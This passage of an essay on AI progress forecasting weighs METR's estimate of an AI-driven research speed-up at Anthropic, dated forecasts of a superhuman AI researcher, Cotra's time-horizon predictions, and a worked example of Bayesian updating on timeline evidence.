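Outsiders cannot properly check the 1.7 figure because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. METR also said that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

The forecasters combined the estimate with several methods:

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
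| Extend Anthropic's chart of automated tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on Epoch's index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

These dates are less independent than they look, since nearly all of the evidence comes from one company. Even with Kokotajlo's aggressive settings, fewer than 4% of the model's runs had reached a 1.7-fold speed-up by November, so the last method would keep fewer than 400 runs out of 10,000, all with unusual settings. If the model is wrong, those runs may match November's figure by accident and predict later progress poorly. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason their model had failed but reached no strong conclusion.

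*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) disputes the 80%. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but not faster growth in the compute used for experiments. If researchers become more productive, a sensible company gives them more compute. Tadepalli calculates that doubling the growth rate of experimental compute would by itself make progress 1.24 times as fast. Dividing 1.9 by 1.24 leaves a factor of only about 1.5 for everything else, including AI.

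Tadepalli also doubts his earlier post's explanation for the acceleration, which was that AI had made Anthropic's researchers seven times as fast. If a team's speed grows with the square root of its size, a sevenfold speed-up is equivalent to having 49 times the staff, so Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its AI models. OpenAI asked its own researchers how much headcount they would give up to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2, and the median answer was 40%. By the same rule, that implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times. But this estimate leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed, and OpenAI's staff may gain less from AI than Anthropic's do.

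In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He agrees with the direction of the revisions but thinks people should have made many of them months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing how fast their research was going.

### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast that the best AI systems would have a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Claude Opus 4.5, then the leader, had a horizon of about five hours. Extrapolating the long-run trend gave somewhat less than 20 hours, and Cotra raised this a little because recent growth might have been faster.

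Within weeks, METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The margin of error was huge, but the model had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once each. In early March, Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by December.

According to Faisal, the horizon had reached about 40 hours, or a work week, by 20 November. If it keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will be about 52 hours at the end of the year. The January forecast would then be about one doubling too low and the March guess about one doubling too high. Extrapolating from Opus 4.5 with a four-month doubling time would have given 47 hours. Cotra had considered the faster rate in January but gave it too little weight, then raised the forecast too far in response to a single striking model.

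### Different milestones, different dates

Two forecasts can differ by decades partly because they are about different milestones. The AI Futures Project's dates for an AC or an SAR cover only programming or AI research, while another forecaster might give 2050 as the date when AI will match top human experts at virtually all mental work.

On Lifland's assumptions, the definition accounts for two years of such a 20-year gap. In the spring of 2026, Lifland's median for an AC was mid-2030. In February, Lifland had expected superintelligence about two years after automated coding, and superintelligence would easily meet the broader milestone. That puts the broader milestone in about 2032, still 18 years before the other forecaster's date.

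Someone with other assumptions could reach a very different split. Tadepalli notes that people who expect superintelligence late often think AI will lack data from fields outside AI research. The other forecaster could expect automated AI research in 2030 but the broader milestone only in 2050. The definition would then explain the whole gap. METR's November report can't be used to decide between these splits, because it only covers AI research.

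Recent results are a reason to move such late dates somewhat earlier. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. But an error over 18 months could come from misjudging one burst of progress, so it is weak evidence about a date more than 20 years away.

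### Deciding in advance what would change the forecast

A forecaster who decides what a result means only after seeing it can fit almost any result to an existing view. Greenblatt partly avoided this in 2025 by saying in advance what very fast progress might look like, such as an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, almost two doublings short, and Greenblatt concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than its historical rate. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), which grades a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027, also lists the evidence that would reverse each of its verdicts.

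It also helps to say which belief the evidence should change. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) treats METR's assessment as strong evidence that AI research will soon be automated, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until superintelligence. The same result can also change two people's forecasts by different amounts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the example of people who expect human-level AI late because they think benchmarks are a poor measure of progress towards it. A low benchmark score should hardly change their dates.

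The size of a revision follows from Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if the idea is true / chance if it is false)

Suppose a forecaster thinks horizons are equally likely to keep doubling every 3.6 months or to return to doubling every seven. Starting from 40 hours in November 2026, the horizon would reach 2,000 hours in mid-2028 at the faster rate and in early 2030 at the slower one. The forecaster writes down a 60% chance that the horizon will be at least 300 hours by November 2027 if the faster rate holds, and a 15% chance if the slower one does.

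If the horizon passes 300 hours, the odds on the faster rate rise from even to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. If it doesn't, they fall to 40 to 85, or 32%. The possible rise is larger than the possible fall but less likely, and on average the two cancel out. Anyone who would move their dates earlier after a high result therefore has to move them later after a low one. Tadepalli suspects that people did not do this in November. They reacted strongly to METR's report but little to Google DeepMind's return to the front of the field, even though DeepMind's published results on research automation looked more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic.

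The forecaster should also reserve some probability for the model being wrong. Suppose that in August someone put the probability that the model was wrong at 20%, and gave a 1.7-fold speed-up by November a 30% chance if it was wrong and a 4% chance if it was right. Seeing that speed-up would raise the probability that the model is wrong to 65%. Widening the range of dates and looking for the fault would then make more sense than relying on the few runs that still fit. If METR's figure might be too high, the probability should rise by less.
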